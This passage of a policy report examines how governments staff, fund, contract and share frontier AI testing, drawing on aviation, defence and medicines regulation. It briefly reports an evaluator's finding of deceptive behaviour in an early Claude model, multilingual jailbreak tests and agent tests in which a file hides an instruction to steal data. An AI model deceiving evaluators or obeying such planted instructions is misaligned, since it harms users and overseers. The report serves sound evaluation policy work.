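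A bill in Congress would give the centre a basis in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money separately. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire.

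OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may prefer dealing with one competent federal tester over meeting separate demands from many states, so OpenAI's backing does not prove that it wants strict testing. Its backing still makes the bill easier for members of both parties to vote for.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or rename and give staff some confidence that their jobs will outlast an election. It would not by itself keep a director in post, as the FDA's loss of its leaders in 2026 showed.

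### What happened to government digital teams

The teams that governments set up to improve their websites and IT are the closest precedent for AISI and CAISI. They too hired technologists from companies on unusual terms and depended at first on one powerful supporter. They have also been around long enough to show what happens when that supporter leaves.

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) began in 2011. Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, backed it and made departments seek approval for large IT projects. Mike Bracken, formerly of the Guardian, ran the team, which replaced hundreds of government websites with GOV.UK. Departments resented losing control of their own projects but could do little about it while Maude was in charge.

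Maude left the Cabinet Office after the 2015 election. Bracken resigned that summer, and several senior colleagues followed. That November GDS still got £450 million for the next four years, but it had more trouble keeping its authority. The National Audit Office reported in 2017 that GDS had struggled to redefine its role, and in 2021 the government gave responsibility for digital strategy to a separate office.

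The government reunited the two in 2025, inside DSIT. The enlarged GDS makes up two of DSIT's six groups, and its GOV.UK One Login service has around 12 million accounts. GDS has outlasted several prime ministers in 15 years, but for some of that time it mainly ran services and had little power to tell a department that its plan was bad. An AI testing unit could decline similarly if it kept its budget and laboratory but ministers stopped asking for its opinion.

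The American teams later declined more sharply. President Obama created the US Digital Service in 2014, after the failure of HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance. It worked from the White House and sent engineers to struggling agencies. Another team, 18F, started that year and charged other agencies for its help. It was part of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing.

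The US Digital Service and 18F both survived the changes to President Trump in 2017 and President Biden in 2021. On the first day of his second term in January 2025, Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for his cost-cutting programme. In February, 21 of its staff resigned together in protest. The General Services Administration closed 18F on 1 March.

The US Digital Service's position in the White House gave it the authority to enter any department, which made it attractive to an administration with a very different purpose. That is a warning for CAISSI. But 18F was further from the White House and had paying customers, and neither protected it. No law had created either team, so the administration could repurpose the Digital Service and close 18F without asking Congress.

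GDS may have fared better than 18F partly because no recent British government has set out to dismantle the civil service on that scale. GDS also ran services that millions of people used, such as GOV.UK, and closing that site would have caused immediate trouble for any minister who tried it. 18F mostly built things that belonged to other agencies and could keep running without it.

AISI has passed part of this test by surviving a change of government, but it has not yet faced a prime minister who wanted to close it. Sunak lost office eight months after Bletchley, and the institute has since worked under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. In 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. The change in emphasis probably helped it survive, though each such change also shows staff that the government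 can redirect their research.

### How long specialists stay

There seem to be no public figures on how long technical staff stay at AISI, the EU AI Office or CAISI. This is a serious gap, because a unit's knowledge of what developers have promised depends on how long its staff stay.

Headcounts give a rough indication of staff turnover. AISI grew from about 90 technical staff in August 2025 to just over 100 by July 2026, while steadily advertising jobs. It could have hired 15 people and lost five, or hired 60 and lost 50. The published totals don't show which, although these would be very different organisations.

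A unit of 100 specialists who stay for two years on average has to hire 50 people a year to remain the same size. If they stay for four years, it has to hire 25. Putting candidates through six stages of selection, including those who fail at the fifth, takes up time that researchers would otherwise spend testing models.

Developers have trouble keeping people too. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI. If these developers lose between a fifth and a third of new staff in two years even with their salaries, a government should expect to lose at least that share. But it could also recruit from those who leave, since some might consider public service.

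Turnover at the top of AISI is easier to see. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up her full-time roles for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became part-time vice-chair. AISI's careers page now describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. In October AISI was inviting interest in the research director's job. By November it had new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

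Within a few months, AISI had replaced or lost most of the leaders it had used to attract recruits. It still published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, which suggests the teams below them could carry on. AISI was also lucky that one of the successors, De Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI when the institute began and so knew why its founders had set it up as they did. But the people designing next year's tests may have joined because of Irving or Leung, and any effect of the leadership changes on them would take a year or two to appear.

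It would cost governments little to publish how many technical staff leave each year, how long they stayed and how many went to AI developers, and to interview those who leave. The interviews would help show whether people leave over pay, slow clearance or frustration that nobody acts on their findings. This matters because a higher allowance would help only with pay.

### What makes a unit last

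Law, special pay, reputation and useful work protect a unit against different things, and none of the three AI bodies has all of them.

Setting out the unit's task in law makes it hard for a new minister to change that task. It does less to protect the unit from neglect, as the vacancies in Brussels showed. The most useful provisions would be specific: a duty to publish findings unless there is a security reason not to, a fixed term for the director, and a power to hire specialists outside the normal competition. AISI already hires this way, but under permissions that the Civil Service Commission and the Treasury could withdraw. Putting the power in law would let the institute promise specialists a career.

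Special pay rules help government recruit specialists, but they need regular review. An allowance that was generous in 2023 can fall far behind in three years if developers keep raising their offers. Senior jobs for specialists who do not want to manage people also help. AISI's Level 7 partly meets this need by paying £145,000 for technical work, but a person who reaches it cannot be promoted further.

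A reputation takes longer to build than either of these and is harder for a hostile minister to remove. It has to belong to the institution, because a famous chief scientist's personal reputation leaves with them. Publishing methods and results under the unit's name, as AISI does, gives outsiders a reason to trust the next team. CAISSI is losing this advantage as long as it does not publish.

Useful work probably matters most, because it gives other people a reason to defend the unit. GDS had millions of users. A testing institute will never have that many, but it can make itself hard to replace within government, for instance by warning Britain's cyber defence agency about a model's abilities before attackers can use them. If a future government tried to close the institute, the agency would have reason to object, because it would need another source of warnings. AISI also publishes Inspect,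 free software for running evaluations, which testers in other countries now use.

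## Contracting the checking out

Even a government with a strong technical unit will leave some checking to others, because no unit has every skill it might need. The government can pay a contractor, rely on an evaluator the developer has engaged, or authorise the developer to check itself on the government's behalf.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who sees the full result | Who bears the cost of a wrong answer |
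|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays a contractor | Government | Government, if the contract requires it | The public, and the officials who accepted the work |
| Developer engages an evaluator | Developer | Developer, and others as far as the developer allows | The public, and the evaluator if its reputation suffers |
| Company checks itself under delegated authority | Company, within the regulator's rules | Company, and the regulator if it asks | The public, and the company if the failure comes to light |

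In every case, the public bears most of the harm from a false reassurance. The company can suffer too. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the American aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, but the risk of such a loss had not stopped it from putting a dangerous aircraft into service.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

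The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new American airliner design before airlines can use it. For more than 50 years it has let some of the manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft well and the FAA has limited staff. In 2005 it created a system for authorising whole companies, each of which runs a unit of employees who act for the FAA. This system gave the FAA less say in who those employees were.

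Delegation was meant to leave routine, low-risk items to the companies so that FAA engineers could concentrate on new or critical ones. That did not happen with the 737 MAX, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

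The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it.

The FAA at first assigned the safety documents on MCAS to its own engineers, but later delegated them to Boeing. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019) reported that Boeing had told the regulator about MCAS in broad terms without fully explaining what the system would do or how forcefully. DW adds that Boeing changed the design of MCAS during certification.

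On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 on board.

### What the FAA no longer understood

The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and other countries' regulators, to examine how it had approved the 737 MAX. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had done its work properly.

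The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. The office supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees who could act for the regulator, more than 60 for each engineer. The panel counted two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience.

The panel also suspected that the engineers reviewing the 737 MAX lacked technical insight because they had not been involved in the work. Delegation can therefore weaken the regulator's ability to supervise the delegated work, because engineers who never assess flight control systems will find it harder each year to ask good questions about them.

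Boeing's designated employees could have made up for this by warning the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them, and its procedures made it hard for them to talk freely to the regulator. The House committee found that they raised some concerns inside Boeing but in several cases did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required it. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designated employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

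The FAA had earlier warnings that the system was not working well. After battery fires on Boeing's 787 in 2013, investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had not noticed the omission. In 2015 the Transportation Department's auditors reported that FAA staff overseeing delegated work often found minor problems such as paperwork errors. In February 2017 unions of FAA engineers and inspectors warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe features. The unions had an interest in keeping the work for their members, but a month later the FAA approved the 737 MAX without noticing the danger in MCAS.

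Both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules. They may be right, because Boeing had presented the aircraft as a new version of one first approved in 1967, so the review concentrated on the changes. Similarly, if a developer describes an AI model as a small update and a government hires a contractor to test only the changes the developer reports, nobody may notice how a new tool affects the rest of the system.

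### The case for letting companies check themselves

Aviation became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated heavily. Deaths per passenger on American commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018 American airlines had one passenger fatality, while the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year.

This record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not that delegation caused the improvement. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigations also contributed. The record covers only American carriers, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on FAA-approved aircraft flown by two foreign airlines. The House committee thought past success had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

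The international panel did not reject delegation either. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, it found that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved. Delegating less is slow. The FAA took almost a decade to review the MAX-7, another model in the family, before approving it in August 2026. The FAA (2026) announced that it had itself done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other new or critical areas.

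The FAA has since found a sensible way to decide when to trust Boeing with one routine task. Each new aircraft needs a certificate confirming that it is safe to fly, which is separate from the approval of its design. The FAA took over this task from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Funk (2026) reports that the two were making similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing.

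The comparison had a weakness, because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and had a strong incentive to be careful while the FAA was deciding. It also covered inspections in which both sides knew what they were looking for, whereas the danger in MCAS lay in a new design. An AI testing body could improve on the method by testing some of the same models as its contractor, without telling the contractor which ones, and comparing the results.

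### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody read properly

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression system and that the crew could not get to. All 14 people on board died.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before it was lost. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the government commissioned from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

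The MOD gave the first two phases of the work to BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built the Nimrod. It hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* summarises what each did.

BAE Systems listed the aircraft's hazards but left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. For many hazards, the company recommended only further work. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the task, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

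QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the company's reports. The MOD's own project team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team did the third phase itself and classed the fatal fire risk as "tolerable".

BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so some doubt about the source of the fuel was reasonable. But that doubt did not excuse the safety case, which had left many hazards unresolved regardless of what started the fire.

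An official with no engineering training could have noticed that 40% of the hazards were still open. Specialist knowledge was needed only to identify which of them could destroy the aircraft. Part of the problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

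The MOD was also losing the people who might have challenged the work. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20% in about five years. The MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and lost aircraft engineering skills. Meanwhile, it was outsourcing more work to industry, so it needed to judge contractors more while it was losing the ability to do so. The leader of the Nimrod team said he had felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a level of senior supervision above him.

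Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. Hardly any of the staff at the Nimrods' base had known that the safety case existed. Their nearest equivalents in AI are the developer's engineers and safety researchers. A developer that paid consultants to write its safety case without involving them would repeat one of the Nimrod mistakes. A government that paid other consultants to approve that safety case could repeat another.

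### Does a competent buyer get better work?

People studied the Nimrod and 737 MAX cases because they ended in disaster. Broader evidence comes from ordinary government contracts. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) examined whether more competent US federal offices get better results from the services and construction work they buy.

They studied contracts worth more than $25,000 from 2010 to 2015. They judged each office's competence by staff skills, incentives and how well colleagues worked together, using a survey of federal employees, as they explain in a VoxEU column.

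Simply comparing offices would be misleading, because a good office may receive the hardest contracts and so have more delays than a weak one. The researchers therefore used the deaths of certain kinds of employee, which can suddenly reduce an office's competence for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts. They found that greater competence significantly reduced delays, cost overruns and the number of renegotiations.

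Cooperation within the office seemed especially important, so an AI body should avoid having one team write its testing contracts while a separate team of specialists sees only the final report.

The study is weaker evidence on whether a competent buyer would catch a wrong answer. A late building is easy to notice, but a contractor can deliver a test on time and within budget that still misses a dangerous ability. Nimrod is better evidence on that point, though it is a single case.

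### Buying tests of AI models

The EU AI Office has reason to use contractors because it has trouble hiring specialists. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into lots on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control.

The arrangement gives the office a say in what contractors test. But the office needs different people to decide whether biological and cyber tests are realistic. Its small safety unit could struggle to review several contractors' work at once.

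CAISI has used a different arrangement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and supplies training data for AI models. Under an agreement announced in February 2025, the two do research together. Such agreements let a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with its partner but not pay it, so Scale has to cover its own costs.

Their first product, published in October 2026, is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject and Scale developed the test, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

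Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

An intelligent customer would still have questions for Scale. A correct answer about chemistry does not show that a novice could make anything with it. Biologists ran a trial in a real laboratory because correct answers in their field have the same limit. The government would also want to know who at Scale can see the private questions. Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. The stake does not mean anyone at Meta has seen the questions, but a government should have a contractual right to check.

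Max Fenkell, a Scale executive, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This is the right division of work, but it requires CAISI to have its own chemists and evaluation specialists. CAISI has a small budget, so it may end up relying on Scale to explain the test that Scale built.

A government can protect itself through the contract, as long as its specialists help to write it. The most useful terms would require the contractor to:

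- hand over every transcript and log, including those from failed runs
- disclose its work for AI developers and their investments in it
- let the government choose some of the tests after the work has begun
- accept that payment depends on the quality of the work and not on the result

BAE Systems' customer did not read what it already had, so the first of these would have helped it little. The contract gives officials the right to look, but someone still has to use that right.

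### Evaluators that developers choose

Developers also invite outside evaluators to examine their models. METR has relied mainly on donations and said in 2025 that it had not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they had given it free access and computing credits. Not being paid removes the most obvious pressure on its findings. But METR still needs developers' cooperation to do its work, and it could lose that cooperation by offending them.

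Apollo Research, a British evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, has shown that an invited evaluator can report unfavourable findings. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice and explained how it had changed the model before release.

This reflects well on both organisations, but it does not show how often evaluators soften their findings or developers keep them private. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed one of METR's reviews. Outsiders would not normally know about a report that a developer chose not to publish.

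A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For some of the several hundred factories in the trial, a team of economists including Esther Duflo assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Other people repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors later earned more for being accurate. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

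The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Its measurements were also easier to check than an AI evaluation, since a second person could test the same chimney. But the remedy would suit AI well. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could choose the evaluator and repeat some of its tests.

### Assurance markets and licensed verifiers

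The British government wants a private industry that checks AI systems, much as accountants check company accounts. Its 2025 plan for this market included an £11 million fund for new testing technology. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the government calculated that the domestic market could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which approves laboratories and inspection bodies, could then certify the firms that meet them. Officials would then have a list of certified suppliers and would not have to investigate each firm from scratch.

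Certification works well where specialists agree on how to do a test. A laboratory can show that it measures lead in drinking water correctly by analysing a sample with a known amount. There is no equivalent sample for a model's tendency to deceive people, so an accreditor might have to settle for checking a firm's staff qualifications and record-keeping. Haddon-Cave criticised audits of safety cases for looking at process instead of substance. The British scheme could have the same fault if it began before the tests were ready. It would also take some of AISI's specialists away from testing models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise when they warn against overstretching them.

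Some proposals would give private checkers more power. In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested a market in private regulators. The government would set safety outcomes and license firms to achieve them, and each developer would have to choose one as its regulator. Competition should encourage the firms to find cheaper and better methods, and they could pay specialists far more than a civil service can.

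A Californian bill from 2025, SB 813, took up a similar idea. Its original version would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have had a defence if sued over injury or damage the model caused.

Critics have good reason to worry that developers would choose the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated those investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A defence against lawsuits would add to the danger by shifting some of the losses caused by a wrong certificate from the developer to the person harmed.

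Supporters can reply that the government would withdraw the licence of a firm that certified dangerous models. This answer is strong for frequent harms, because officials could compare the records of each firm's clients, but weak for catastrophes, because a careless verifier might operate for years before one occurred. To catch such a firm, the government would need its own specialists to retest some of the models the firm had passed.

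Licensing could still be useful if the government chose the verifier for each model, as in Gujarat, and the certificate gave no protection from lawsuits. Developers would like this version less, and fewer firms might want to take part.

### The smallest team that could reject a report

Two technical people for each Boeing programme appeared to be too few, especially when some of them were beginners. This is only a rough guide for AI, because an airliner has many more separate systems than an AI evaluation has parts, so the number of AI specialists has to be based on the work they will do.

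The estimate below uses the earlier example of 12 models a year and four risk areas, which gives 48 contractors' reports. The times are assumptions.

| Task | Time | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Specify each test | Half a week per report | 24 |
| Read each report, with a sample of its logs | One and a half weeks per report | 72 |
| Rerun part of each test | One week per report | 48 |
| Build a small private test in each risk area | 20 weeks per area | 80 |
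| Total | | 224 |

Each specialist also needs time for original testing or research. If this takes a quarter of their 42 working weeks, about 31 weeks remain for supervising contractors, and the work requires just over seven specialists. Eight is a safer minimum because it allows two for each risk area, so a colleague can take over if one resigns.

The team would also need two engineers to run the models and check the contractors' software, a statistician, and a technically trained head who can reject a report. That makes 12 people, plus support from contract staff and lawyers. On the same assumptions, testing everything in-house would require 21 specialists, not counting a head or support staff.

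Reading the logs is probably the best use of the specialists' time. Suppose a contractor reports that a model failed a hacking test 200 times, but a software fault spoiled 10% of the attempts. A specialist who read 20 attempts chosen at random would have a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one spoiled attempt. The team could then send the report back without repeating the whole test.

Eight specialists would have about 28 person-weeks to spare each year, enough to repeat two full tests in-house when a contractor's answer looked wrong. If developers released twice as many models, the team would need 12 specialists. A government that could afford only four should drop some risk areas and keep two people on each of the others.

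## Sharing assessments between governments

Most countries will never employ as many frontier AI specialists as AISI, which has a hundred. Some would struggle to find even the 12 people needed to supervise contractors properly. They could share the work with other governments, as medicines regulators have done for decades. EU countries pool their drug assessors, and many smaller regulators practise reliance, using another regulator's assessment as a basis for their own decision.

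### How Europe pools its drug assessors

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates many new drugs for the whole EU, but the staff of national regulators do most of the scientific work. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the agency coordinates more than 50 national authorities and can draw on over 5,000 experts. A country with two good toxicologists can contribute them without employing every other specialist that a drug review needs.

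The company sends a single application to EMA. A committee with a member from each country chooses two of its members, from different countries, to lead the assessment. These two, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, assemble teams of assessors, mostly from their own national regulators. The other members comment on the teams' findings, and the committee sends questions to the company. The committee has up to 210 days to reach an opinion, not counting the time the company takes to answer. The European Commission then makes a decision that applies in every member state.

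Lead assessors can also bring in experts from other countries, as EMA's *European medicines regulatory network* explains. Almost all eligible countries had joined at least one such team within four years, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Multinational Approach Brings All But Two Member States Into New Drug*. Joining one team is limited participation, but it lets a small regulator's staff work on a kind of drug they might never have assessed at home.

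EMA pays national regulators for this work. It reports paying them €234.67 million in 2025, a third more than the year before and equal to 39% of its revenue. A finance ministry that wants to cut a regulator's specialists therefore has to consider the income they bring in.

Having two lead assessors protects against one country's mistakes but takes more of scarce experts' time. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* describes a two-year pilot in which one lead assessor handles simpler applications to sell biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological drugs.

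### What a relying regulator still has to do

Under the World Health Organization's guidance, a regulator that relies on another's assessment gives it significant weight but stays responsible for its own decision. In Singapore, for example, if at least two regulators on the Health Sciences Authority's trusted list have approved a drug, the company can give the authority the full assessment report from one of them. The authority then checks that report instead of repeating the whole review.

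Its target for this route is 60 working days, compared with 180 when there is only one trusted approval and 270 for a full evaluation. These targets aren't measured averages, but they suggest how much work the authority expects to avoid. The table shows what work would remain for a drug and for an AI model.

| Task | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that it is the same product | Compare the ingredients, dose and factory | Check the model's digital fingerprint, its filters and its tools |
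| Look for local differences | Consider climate, common diseases and other available treatments | Test local languages and consider which local systems an attacker might target |
| Judge the foreign report | Read the full reasoning and ask about gaps | Read the full report and a sample of the logs |
| Watch for later harm | Collect reports of side effects | Collect incident reports and look again after major updates |

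Judging a shared report takes the most expertise, because trusted regulators can disagree. Six months after the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusing it. A government that relied on either agency would have needed someone who could explain why the other was wrong.

### The international network and its joint tests

The nearest AI equivalent is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it took its present name after a meeting in San Diego, when the UK became its coordinator. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

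The network does not approve models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice guidance, which covers how to choose a test, get the best performance from a model, and record settings and scoring so that others can compare results. Drug regulators already have a common application format, which makes foreign assessments much easier to follow.

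Members have also published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the first in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili on a test of general knowledge.

Part of the second test, in February 2025, checked whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how Singapore gave up to 699 prompts in each language to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Another model scored the answers, and people working in each language checked the scores. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of the English ones, and safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning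 and then part of the harmful instructions.

The third test, in July 2025, examined agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two models in each language on 156 tasks involving fraud or private information. Some tasks required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data. The better model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed about 23%.

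These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. Agents made mistakes carrying out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Each result came from a single run, so chance alone could move a 46% score in one language by about eight percentage points either way.

The scoring was also unreliable. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

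No government could have used these results to make a decision about a particular model. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but did not say which model got which score, and Seah and colleagues did not name theirs. These omissions were reasonable because the members mainly wanted to improve their methods, but a regulator can rely on an assessment only if it knows which product it covers.

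Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network up to October 2026, but the Korean and Singaporean institutes ran their own follow-up. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes how it used more realistic tasks to test whether agents leak data during ordinary customer service and office work.

### Who learned to run the tests

Adan and colleagues also used the published reports to work out what each member had done in the three joint tests.

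| Member | Tests it led or co-led | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Japan, United States | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them on its own software and supplied the scoring method. It is unclear from the reports whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles, and the reports may omit some of the work. A lack of money cannot fully explain the division of roles, because Canada is a rich country. Translating prompts and checking answers is useful, but it does not teach people how to set up a test or find out why one failed, and a government that relies on another's assessments needs someone who can do both.

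AISI's Inspect software may help more countries learn this. Testers can use it to give a model tasks and tools, score the results and log each step. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use it. An institute with Inspect can rerun AISI's published tests without writing its own software. But a fault in shared software could spoil the same test in two countries, and the matching results would look like confirmation. The network ran its fraud and leakage tests on Singapore's Moonshot software, so members have at least one alternative for checking important results.

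### What smaller institutes can do

Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre. Adan and colleagues estimate that Singapore supplied 12 authors for each of the last two joint reports. These authors may not all have worked on the tests full-time, but a group of that size led both exercises.

South Korea put its institute inside a government electronics research institute and planned for about 30 staff when it opened in November 2024. In the third joint test, the South Korean institute studied whether a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, affects safety. It ran the tasks five times at each of 11 temperatures and found no significant difference. A small institute can answer a narrow question like this properly and save larger ones the work.

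Canada's institute opened the same month inside the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's yearly budget. Outside research bodies do much of its work. Australia took part in the second joint test through researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A country can therefore join a test before it has built much of an institute.

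In June 2026, Germany decided to create an AI security institute. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, reports that four cities were competing to host it and that experts disagreed about whether it should study only frontier threats or also subjects such as privacy and employment. Because the institute is starting late, a narrow remit would suit it better, as it could take on a subject that its partners cover badly.

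According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with few resources to first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision. It then advises them to run a quick test and go deeper only if the test finds something.

### The EU's 60 experts

The EU also has a pool of AI experts, its Scientific Panel, but they serve as individuals and do not represent national regulators. The rules on EUR-Lex allow at most three experts from any country and require at least four-fifths to come from the EU or other European Economic Area countries. The European Commission's list includes nationals of all 27 member states, and 49 of the 60 experts count toward the four-fifths minimum.

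Members serve two-year terms, and most work at universities. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and four other members belong or have belonged to the same research centre at the University of Cambridge, so members could share blind spots despite their mix of nationalities. In November the list still included Alessandro Abate, who was by then the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

The scientific panel needs a simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert. With the support of a third of its members, it can ask the office to demand information from a developer, but the office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control and on how to monitor them.

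A rapporteur on the AI panel can lead a particular task, as at EMA, but an EMA rapporteur can call on a national regulator's staff, and EMA pays the regulator for the work. A professor on the panel has a university job and perhaps a few students to help. The panel can tell the AI Office that a developer's evidence is weak, but it is not set up to run a large testing programme.

### Dividing the tests between countries

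Several small countries could copy EMA's method more closely by each leading on one risk. The earlier illustration, with 12 models a year and four risk areas, required 880 person-weeks of testing and tool-building. Split among four countries, that is 220 person-weeks each, or the work of just over five specialists. Each country would also have to read 36 reports from the other three. At a week and a half per report, this would take 54 person-weeks, or a little more than one specialist.

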